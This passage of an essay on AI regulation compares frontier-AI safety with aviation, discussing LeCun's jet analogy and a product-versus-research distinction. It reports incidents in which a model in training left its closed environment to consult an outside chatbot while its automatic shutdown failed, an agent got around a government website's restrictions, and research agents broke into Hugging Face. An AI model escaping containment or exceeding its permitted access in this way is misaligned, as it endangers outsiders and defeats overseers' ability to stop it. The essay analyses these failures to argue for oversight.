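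TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

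Containment failed twice, when the model reached the internet and when the emergency stop didn't work. Asking a chatbot for help is much less alarming than breaking into a company, as happened in July, but to finish its task the model had still left an environment that was meant to be closed. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with more work on alignment, so it thought the model's conduct needed fixing as well as the containment.

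The pause covered training, tests and any tool use by the company's most capable models, and ended on 1 October after eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new system in November, with separate protections for research, staff use and public release. Frontier training now has no live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

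Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours. But the September model also had an automatic shutdown, which failed the first time it was needed. OpenAI will have to test the new shutdown repeatedly, preferably with outside observers.

All this was the kind of engineering LeCun wants, but it took time, and OpenAI got that time by pausing its strongest models. If it had kept them running while it fixed its safeguards, it would have taken the same risk again every day.

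### Are AI models like jets?

LeCun made the comparison with jets before he visited Seoul, saying in the July 2025 talk that an AI system was about as likely to harm people as the next jetliner was to blow up. He was thinking of the objective-driven systems he expects, so the incidents of 2026 don't refute him, but they do show that the comparison doesn't yet apply to today's agents.

The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also goes through careful testing and needs a government agency's approval. Chatbots have no such rule, he said, because the risk of major harm is small.

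Good design and certification are only part of why flying is safe. Airlines have to report accidents, and independent investigators publish what went wrong. American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If an aircraft model turns out to be dangerous, the authorities can ground all planes of that model.

The Boeing 737 MAX needed both engineering and limits. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and when the sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. The aircraft had passed certification, partly because the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Engineers eventually repaired the design, but the regulator grounded the aircraft in the United States for about 20 months while they worked. The hospital robot with a bad world model makes the same kind of error, since its software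 works as designed on false information.

AI companies are still bad at reporting incidents. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. Prompt publication can help people recognise a problem. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents.

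OpenAI acted responsibly in September when it effectively suspended use of its own models. But the company also decided when to resume and which fixes were good enough, while it had an expensive training run waiting.

Jet engineers can also learn from millions of flights, because airlines fly nearly identical aircraft for decades. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and its users give it tasks that nobody has tested it on. Even if AI companies copied every aviation rule, they would need a long time to collect comparable evidence.

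### Products and research

In his answer to Thompson, LeCun separates products from research. Authorities can check a medical AI before a hospital uses it, while scientists remain free to study and build what they like. He draws the line less sharply in his conversation with Manyika, where he accepts that safety might justify publishing less as work gets closer to a product, but warns that secrecy slows down the people who practise it.

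There are good reasons to regulate products rather than research. Most research is harmless, and a regulator can test a finished product much more easily than an idea. Rules on research would also burden universities most, because they have less money for lawyers than Anthropic or OpenAI.

But rules that applied only once a product was sold would not have covered OpenAI's two escapes. The company never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and the September model was still in training. The people at Hugging Face hadn't bought anything or agreed to take part in an experiment. Distinguishing products from experiments doesn't protect outsiders as long as research models can attack them.

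LeCun's examples don't support complete freedom for research either. He mentioned clinical trials, which are experiments that need permission before there is any product to sell. An aircraft manufacturer also needs permission to fly a prototype. In both cases the rules cover experiments that could hurt people and don't restrict most other research.

AI could have a similar rule. A company would have to show an outside inspector that its containment, monitoring and emergency stop all work before running an agent that can break into well-protected computers. A student training a small model would need no permission, and neither would AMI Labs for a robot that moves cups around a table. LeCun might accept this as an engineering standard. It would still be a limit, because a company that failed the inspection could not run the agent until it passed.

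This is close to the pacing Amodei prefers, in which safety measures have to catch up first. His separate speed limit on self-improving AI is harder to justify from these incidents, since it would also slow a company whose containment worked perfectly.
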